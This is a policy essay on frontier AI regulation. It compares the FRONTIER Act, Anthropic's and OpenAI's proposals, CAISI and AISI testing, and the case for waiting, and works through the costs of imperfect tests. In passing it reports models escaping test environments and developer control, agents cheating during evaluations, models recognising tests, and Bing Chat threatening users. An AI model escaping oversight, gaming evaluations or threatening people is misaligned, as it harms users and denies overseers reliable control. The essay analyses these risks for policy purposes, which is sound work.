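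Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, and it has changed since. The July text, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Trahan's office, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* describes its three tiers of developer. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), also from Trahan's office, explains that all frontier developers must publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. Large developers must also publish a safety plan and have an auditor check each year that they follow it. Very large developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, must also hire an IVO.

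An IVO has a harder job than an auditor, who can find that a company follows its safety plan perfectly even if the plan is useless. The IVO has to judge whether the plan would keep the risk of catastrophe acceptably low. Under a June draft of the bill, verifiers could make that judgement but could not force the company to change anything, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Under the July bill, IVOs would report to CAISI at least twice a year, and a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block a model.

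It is unclear who would decide what "acceptably low" means. Supporters say that the FRONTIER Act puts the government in charge of the standard, while Hashim and colleagues say that the revised version contains no binding federal safety standards. Both may be right if the Commerce Department sets standards for the verifiers but none for the models. In that case, the verifiers, which are private firms paid by the five or so companies they judge, would decide how much danger the public should accept.

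Anthropic's draft sets the highest bar for stopping a model. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could act only against a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it, and the Commerce Department could then go to a federal judge in Washington. No other agency could suspend the model.

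Anthropic lost two models in June because of a letter from the Commerce Department, so it has an obvious interest in making the government go through a judge. A judge would also have asked for the evidence, which nobody outside the government got at the time. But the draft's damage threshold looks too high. No incident that AI companies have disclosed caused anything like $1 billion in losses, so a court might well have refused to stop a model that had already broken into several organisations. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

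OpenAI's blueprint would require CAISI to evaluate every covered model before release, but CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The American AI Security Act would also let a developer go ahead if the NSA's review was late. Deadlines protect companies from long agency delays. But as the Institute for Security and Technology says of the blueprint, an evaluation requirement is only as strong as the agency's capacity to keep up. If Congress passed one of these proposals without money for staff, companies could comply and still release models that nobody had finished testing.

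An earlier bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal comes closest to writing "test first" into law. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to submit them to the Energy Department for testing before sale, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Under the text on congress.wiki, the department would then use the results to recommend standards, certification and possibly licensing. Even this bill starts with a binding duty on developers, because without one the department might have nothing to test.

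Some of the bills have gaps that a tester would spot quickly. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down the most powerful systems after a serious incident. The bill covers only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill appeared, started in a test.

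States may act before the federal government does. Illinois legislators have passed SB 315, which requires third-party audits, and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*. The SAFE, MONITOR and revised FRONTIER proposals would leave stronger state laws in place, but Anthropic's draft would override some of them.

### What is government testing for once companies have auditors?

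The Accord's signatories should have hired outside auditors by 31 December. If they do, a member of Congress could reasonably ask why taxpayers should pay CAISI to look at the same models.

One reason is that some models will have no auditor. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI, for example, did not sign the Accord, and CAISI's reports are among the few independent sources on what their models can do. Private auditors also can't study some subjects, such as nuclear weapons.

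CAISI could also check the auditors by repeating a sample of their tests, as the EPA does with carmakers. The Foundation for American Innovation expects the fear of losing a licence to keep verifiers honest. That works only if the Commerce Department can recognise shoddy work, which it will seldom do if nobody in government can rerun the tests. The Foundation also wants a strong government measurement office alongside the private verifiers.

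CAISI can give every company's model the same tasks under the same conditions, while an auditor sees only its own clients' models. Officials need that comparison to decide whether a new model is unusually dangerous or merely as capable as three others already on sale, which was the point in dispute over Fable 5. If a future law sends such disputes to court, the government will also need a witness who has tested the model and can answer questions from the company's lawyers.

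The government is also a large customer. CAISI is helping the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, test AI tools on the work civil servants do, according to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*. A company's auditor has no reason to check whether a model handles benefit claims correctly.

Once competent auditors exist, CAISI could stop trying to assess every American release in full, leave routine work to the auditors, and spend its time on classified subjects, foreign models, spot checks and emergencies.

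### What the state needs to know

Even a government that built no tests would need people who could read the record of an agent's run and notice that it cheated, and who knew to ask how many tokens the auditor allowed and how many clean runs there were. They would need enough biology or security knowledge to see that a test had missed the dangerous step. Some would need security clearance, and some would need to know how to run a large model safely on government computers. Lawyers and inspectors would have to license auditors and be willing to take a licence away. Setting the acceptable level of risk is not a technical skill, and somebody accountable to voters would have to do it.

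A useful check, in the spirit of Adan and colleagues, is whether the office could repeat an important evaluation next month without permission from the company, the auditor or a cloud provider. CAISI can do this for open-weight models, but for closed models it would need a legal right of access, however much expertise it had.

Expertise also costs more than Congress has been paying. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, describes a June draft that would have given CAISI special powers over hiring and pay and $100 million a year, compared with about $15 million now. That is slightly more than AISI's current budget. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* also recommends faster hiring and competitive salaries. These may matter as much as the total budget, since CAISI recruits from the same small group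 of people as the companies and their future auditors.

The best practical reason for the state to keep building a few tests is that it needs staff who can judge outside ones. Few people good enough to judge a frontier evaluation would take a job that consisted of reading other people's reports, and those who did would soon fall behind as methods changed. They could instead build the classified tests that only the government can write.

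## Should rules wait until the government can test?

A government that needs staff who have built tests could train them before it writes its rules. Several well-informed people favor roughly this approach, and their arguments are strongest when applied to rules that ban something or set a limit. Critics reply that other rules, such as a duty to report incidents, are the quickest way to get the evidence everyone wants.

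### The case for waiting

If a legislature can't measure a danger, it has to describe it in words and leave officials to decide what they mean. Some recent proposals would pause recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) asks whether a coding agent that improves a company's training software would count. Without an enforceable definition, he writes, "I'm not sure what a ban would actually prohibit". Under a vague rule, a company also can't show that officials have made a mistake. During the June dispute over Fable 5, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner complained that "we have no neutral way to settle it".

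A precise rule with a poor measure can be worse than a vague one. Once a score has legal consequences, companies try to raise the score rather than improve what it measures, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Volkswagen did this by cheating on emissions tests, but it can also happen without fraud. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues against waiting, but it cites a 2024 study which found that many benchmarks of harmlessness mostly reflected a model's general ability. If a law set a minimum score on such a benchmark, a company could pass by making its model more capable, and possibly more dangerous.

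Early rules may also be hard to undo. Dean Ball, the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, made this argument in a September 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. He favored waiting even though he put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80–90%. He said that "regulation invites path dependency" and that nobody yet knows whether AI companies will end up more like utilities or like Standard Oil. In his view, "you can't govern the technology until you have a better sense of that". Rules that discouraged open-weight models, for instance, might reduce misuse but leave a few companies with far too much power.

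Numerical thresholds go out of date especially fast. The economist Robin Hanson estimates in *AI Pause Regs Look Risky*, on Overcoming Bias, that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year for four years. A rule written for a fixed level of ability might therefore cover a handful of firms at first and many more soon after. Forecasts are a poor guide to how quickly this will happen. Winter and Bullock note in *Radical Optionality* that for over a decade official projections showed solar power levelling off while the industry grew by about 25% a year.

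*The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025) uses the finance concept of a "real option" to explain what a government loses by acting early. A company that can invest now or later holds a real option, which is valuable because the company will have more information later. On this view, a new rule's benefits must exceed its costs by at least the value of the flexibility the government gives up. Rinehart adds that AI would still be regulated in the meantime, because consumer protection, product recall and discrimination law already apply.

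A hasty rule may not survive in court either. In 1972, a court struck down the car safety agency's first airbag requirement because the agency's crash dummy gave inconsistent readings. A rule that survives must still be enforced. At a panel reported in Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026), the law scholar Kevin Frazier warned that only people with enough computing power can do the research "we need to hold these labs accountable". A government without that computing power would have to rely on the companies' own results, and its rule would make those results look official.

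Versions of this view are common in 2026. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wants to avoid "rigid rules that could smother a fast-moving technology". In the Washington Examiner article *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (29 May 2026), he recommends relying on CAISI's voluntary testing to give the government and the public early warning. The public soon lost most of that early warning, because in June the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also criticised people who "called for extreme actions without having the evidence that would justify them", in an essay quoted by Lawfare. But his company wants a law that would let the government block unsafe models, so people who ask for evidence do not always want to delay regulation.

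### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues accept part of this case. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They concede that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they argue that the less a government knows, the more it needs process rules.

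Casper and colleagues list 15 such measures, including registering advanced models with the government, paying for outside risk assessments, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. None requires officials to know in advance which danger matters most. The researchers then checked which of the measures seven jurisdictions had in place in February 2025. The European Union had nine in full and five in part. Britain and the United States each had one in full, a public institute for studying AI risk. So the two countries with the best-known testing bodies were doing very little to make companies give those bodies information, though American states have since passed laws of this kind.

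Without such duties, some of the evidence may never exist. American lawyers commonly advise companies to be careful about writing down dangers in their products, because an engineer's worried email can decide a lawsuit. Other evidence stays private. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat, an AI assistant for searching the web, threatened some users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published an account of what went wrong. A testing body could not have learned the cause by examining later versions.

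A clean record can also mislead. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine times before the launch that destroyed it. Nine successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28%, by the earlier arithmetic for clean trials.

"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" argues that industries have used the demand for proof to buy time. It prints a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco beside a 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing a California AI bill, and invites the reader to guess which is which. The two are hard to tell apart because both ask for firmer evidence before acting. But the resemblance proves little about AI. The tobacco testimony was wrong because strong evidence against smoking already existed, whereas evidence that AI models could cause mass casualties was thin in 2024.

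S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who came to regret his part in the industry's campaign, said that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". "Always" is too strong, because the effect depends on who must supply the proof. A demand for proof delays regulation when officials must meet it before they can act. The FDA instead demands scientific proof from companies before they can sell a drug, which restrains the industry. People who call for "evidence-based" AI policy often don't say who has to produce the evidence.

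The 2025 paper's targets included a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, and 16 others. The article argued that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopted policies that were hard to reverse. Casper and colleagues noted that five of the 17 authors had industry ties that the article did not disclose. That complaint is fair, but it does not settle whether the argument was right.

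In July 2025 Bommasani and 19 co-authors, many of them from the first group, published "Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy" in Science. He said in Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025) that it aimed to produce evidence faster so that governments avoid "being paralyzed". The paper recommends that companies disclose more about how they reduce risks, that outsiders test models before release and publish the conditions of their tests, and that the law protect researchers who examine models in good faith. These recommendations are close to the list from Casper and colleagues. By mid-2025 the two groups mostly agreed on what to do first, though people still cite them as opponents.

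Casper and colleagues expect two objections. The first is that their measures would burden companies, and they answer that the leading developers have already promised to do the most expensive ones. The second is that reporting duties lead to stricter rules. They reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded politicians, which is how a democracy should work. Hanson would not accept that, since he thinks agencies tend to widen their powers even when neither the technology nor public opinion has changed. He may be right about agencies in general, but that is an odd reason to keep the information from everyone. Even Rinehart writes that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention", which seems to support reporting duties.

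People who want regulation to wait for the science also have to say who will decide when the evidence is good enough. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence that reaches American regulators through public comments, points out that no single body is in a position to form an expert consensus on AI. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes giving that role to one of the largest AI research conferences. But Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were all among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS in 2023, so companies facing regulation would help to make the decision.

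### The circular problem

To test a closed model before release, a government needs either the developer's permission or a law that lets it test without permission. If it must test before it legislates, it can't pass that law, so it can't start testing or legislating until a developer agrees.

Britain has come close to this position. In an April 2026 answer in Hansard, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI's role was to build an evidence base to inform government decisions. The government had earlier told MPs that it would put the institute on a statutory footing and shortly consult on binding rules, according to Society for Computers and Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. It has done neither, and on 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to the chair of the Commons business committee that ministers were keeping "the full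 range of potential interventions under consideration". AISI had no access to the newest American models on that date.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents or act when a public assessment differs from their own.

Governments can do some testing before they regulate, however. AISI has tested many models without any legal power, and anyone can test an open-weight model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, all through access that developers gave voluntarily. Voluntary access can therefore get a testing body started. But it is least dependable when a developer is in a hurry, has a bad result to hide or is under pressure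 from its own government, which is when officials most need to see the model.

Governments can pass a law on access before they have a finished test. The law has to specify which companies it covers, what testers may see and how they must protect it, but not what score is dangerous. Australia is attempting this. On 10 November 2026 its government announced that frontier AI companies operating there would have to allow independent evaluation and report incidents promptly, and proposed a new regulator to enforce this. A parliamentary committee then recommended placing evaluators inside the companies with "employee-like access", according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). None of these proposals is law yet.

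The Australian committee also addressed the worry that companies are more candid with a body that can't punish them. It suggested that regulators should not be able to impose penalties on the basis of certain information that companies must report, though they could still investigate independently. Casper and colleagues, by contrast, want courts to be able to compare different developers' safety documents, so that careless companies lose lawsuits. Both ideas are reasonable, but they conflict, because a company will write more guardedly if its documents can be used against it in court, and will have less reason to fix the problems they describe if they can't. A legislature could protect prompt incident reports and still let courts examine routine safety plans.

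An access law can't cover every developer. Most of the strongest models come from companies based in the United States and China, and the Australian committee suggests that firms training abroad could satisfy the rule through the international network of safety institutes. That would depend on cooperation from the US government, which AISI lost for about six weeks this autumn.

### What an imperfect test can justify

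Real tests make mistakes at some rate, and a government can work out how much harm those mistakes would do. People debating whether to wait often assume instead that a test is either ready or not. The numbers that follow are invented.

Suppose companies release 100 models and 5 of them are dangerous. A test catches 80% of the dangerous ones but wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
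|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Safe | 9.5 | 85.5 | 95 |
| Total | 13.5 | 86.5 | 100 |

The test flags 13 or 14 models, and 4 of them are dangerous. If *p* is the share of all models that are dangerous, *s* the share of dangerous models that the test catches and *f* the share of safe models that it wrongly flags, then the chance that a flagged model is dangerous is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f) = 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.095) ≈ 30%

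A flagged model has a 30% chance of being dangerous, six times the 5% chance for a model picked at random. That justifies a closer look but hardly a ban, since banning flagged models would remove more than two safe models for every dangerous one.

The chance that a flagged model is actually dangerous depends heavily on how many models are dangerous to begin with, which the test can't measure. If 1 model in 100 were dangerous, a flagged model would have only a 7% chance of being dangerous, compared with 67% if 20 in 100 were. The best sources for the share of dangerous models are incident reports and records of real use, most of which developers hold.

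Whether to ban a model also depends on the size of the possible harms and benefits. Suppose that blocking a model permanently costs £1 billion in lost benefits, and that holding it back for a second, slower test costs £100 million. Suppose also that the second test catches 90% of the dangerous models it is given and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. The table shows the total cost of four policies for the 100 models, in billions of pounds, including harm from dangerous models and lost benefits.

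| Policy | Each dangerous release does £1bn of harm | £10bn | £100bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release everything | **5** | 50 | 500 |
| Hold flagged models and block those that fail again | 6.8 | **19.4** | 145.4 |
| Block every flagged model | 14.5 | 23.5 | 113.5 |
| Block all 100 | 100 | 100 | **100** |

*Bold marks the cheapest policy in each column.*

The test is equally accurate in all three columns, but the best policy differs in each. When the harm is small, officials should leave the models alone. In the middle column, they should take the closer look. When the harm is enormous, blocking every model does the least damage overall, because the one dangerous model that the test misses would do as much damage as banning all 100.

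The cost of delay also matters. If holding a model cost £500 million instead of £100 million, the closer look in the middle column would cost £24.8 billion, slightly more than blocking every flagged model. A second test is useful only if someone can run it quickly, which is a good reason to pay for a testing body. Nobody has published a careful estimate of what the restrictions on GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 cost.

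The same numbers can be used to estimate the cost of Rinehart's option. In the middle column, if the government waited while companies released the next 100 models unchecked, and researchers meanwhile cut the test's false alarms from 10% to 2%, blocking flagged models would then cost £15.9 billion per hundred. That is £3.5 billion less than the closer look with the old test, but waiting would have cost an extra £30.6 billion over the first hundred. The government would need nearly 900 more models to recover that money, and would recover it only if an early law would have permanently required the old test. If the law let officials switch tests, waiting would gain nothing. In the first column, releasing everything is cheapest with either test, so waiting adds no cost.

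These sums leave out three problems. Two tests may miss the same danger, for example if the model recognises both as tests. Blocking a model prevents much less harm if a rival already sells one that can do the same, as Anthropic said about Fable 5. Nobody can put a sensible price on a disaster that kills a large part of humanity.

### Positions in between

Most serious proposals now call for passing some rules right away, but not all of them. The most common sequence is to require disclosure now and set performance standards later. California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws on transparency, safety plans and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

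California has gone furthest along this path. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks, and asked for safeguards "rooted in science and fact". He then worked with a group of academics, who produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). A narrower disclosure bill, SB 53, followed in 2025. Ball, a leading sceptic of AI regulation, had opposed SB 1047 but supported SB 53, partly because new "reasoning" models had impressed him. He told Wiblin that governments "can do small things now", so he did not think a disclosure law had to wait.

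On 18 November 2026 Newsom recommended that the state set baseline standards, require independent testing during training as well as before release, and allow officials to order an emergency shutdown, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). One of his advisers was Alondra Nelson, a co-author of the Science paper. The recommendations followed dozens of incidents in which models had escaped test environments. They came two years after the veto, so starting with disclosure did not keep the state from going further. But companies had announced several of the worst incidents themselves, and it is hard to say how much of the new evidence the disclosure law produced.

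Another approach is to agree in advance what will happen if a test gives a certain result. Paskov and colleagues describe how sixteen companies did a version of this in 2024, when they promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable and to check whether their models had crossed them. Governments use similar rules in fiscal and disaster policy. This approach lets people who disagree about when AI will become dangerous still agree on the response. The June executive order uses it by making a model eligible for review if it gets a certain score on the NSA's benchmark.

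A trigger needs a better test than a disclosure rule does, because if the test scores a model too low, the model escapes the consequence. The worked example suggests matching the consequence to the quality of the test. A rough test can trigger a second look, but only a good one should trigger a ban. Someone also has to choose the trigger. Lorica asks who would set the criteria for deciding whether a model is safe enough to help build its successor. Under the 2024 promises, the companies set the criteria themselves.

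Lawmakers can also write rules that expire or that officials must review by a certain date. This addresses Ball's fear of lock-in and Hanson's fear of agencies that keep growing, because supporters have to make their case again. Temporary rules work only if somebody collects evidence in the meantime. When Virginia's conditions on police face recognition expired in July 2026, the state had almost no data on how they had worked. A legislature that wants to learn from a temporary rule should include a data collection requirement in it.

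Winter and Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI want governments to avoid over-regulation for now while building the capacity to regulate well later, through reporting requirements, whistleblower protections, testing capacity and legal definitions that officials can update faster than a statute. They think the burden on companies would be negligible and that taxpayers would bear most of the cost. That seems right for whistleblower protections, but less obviously right for mandatory testing before release, which they also include and which can delay a product. Their main reply to people who would rather wait is that institutions take years to build, so a government that starts when the danger is obvious will probably start too late.

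### What the dispute turns on

Some of the disagreement rests on the assumption that companies are left alone if a government passes no law. The American ban of June 2026, which relied on existing export controls, contradicts this. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, call stretching old laws to cover new technology "regulatory debt", and cite legal scholars who find this kind of presidential action less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute. Two weeks before the ban, Londoño had warned against panic. He was right that panic would be a bad way to make policy, but without a statute there was little to stop it.

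Governments can develop useful tests while they wait to regulate, as AISI, CAISI and NIST all did before any law relied on their tests. But waiting doesn't always lead to tests, and sometimes a law prompts the work. Britain has waited since 2023 without saying what result would end the wait, while in Europe the standards bodies began work on standards for the high-risk rules because of the law.

The evidence for the fear of lock-in is mixed. The EU postponed its high-risk duties, and the American car agency replaced its faulty dummy, within about a year. Specific details, such as the name of the test in Virginia's statute, went out of date fastest. Broad duties to supply evidence, like the one in the 1938 drug law, lasted much longer. This supports the sceptics on numerical thresholds but their critics on disclosure.

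The cases can't show how bad the worst outcome would be, or whether anyone could reverse it. Casper and colleagues, Winter and Bullock, and Ball could probably agree on a reporting law. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, would consider such a law far from sufficient. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects advanced AI to escape human control by default, and they call today's light-touch approach "extremely unsafe". They want governments to build the power to halt AI development before it is needed, and then to halt development.

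Ball, like Barnett and Scher, thinks superintelligence is likely to arrive fairly soon, but they disagree about what would go wrong. Ball worries less about AI escaping control than about a few companies or governments gaining too much power through it, and a strong regulator created in a hurry could make that worse. Barnett and Scher think loss of control would probably end in human extinction, so their view belongs in the right-hand column of the table, where even a good test misses too much.
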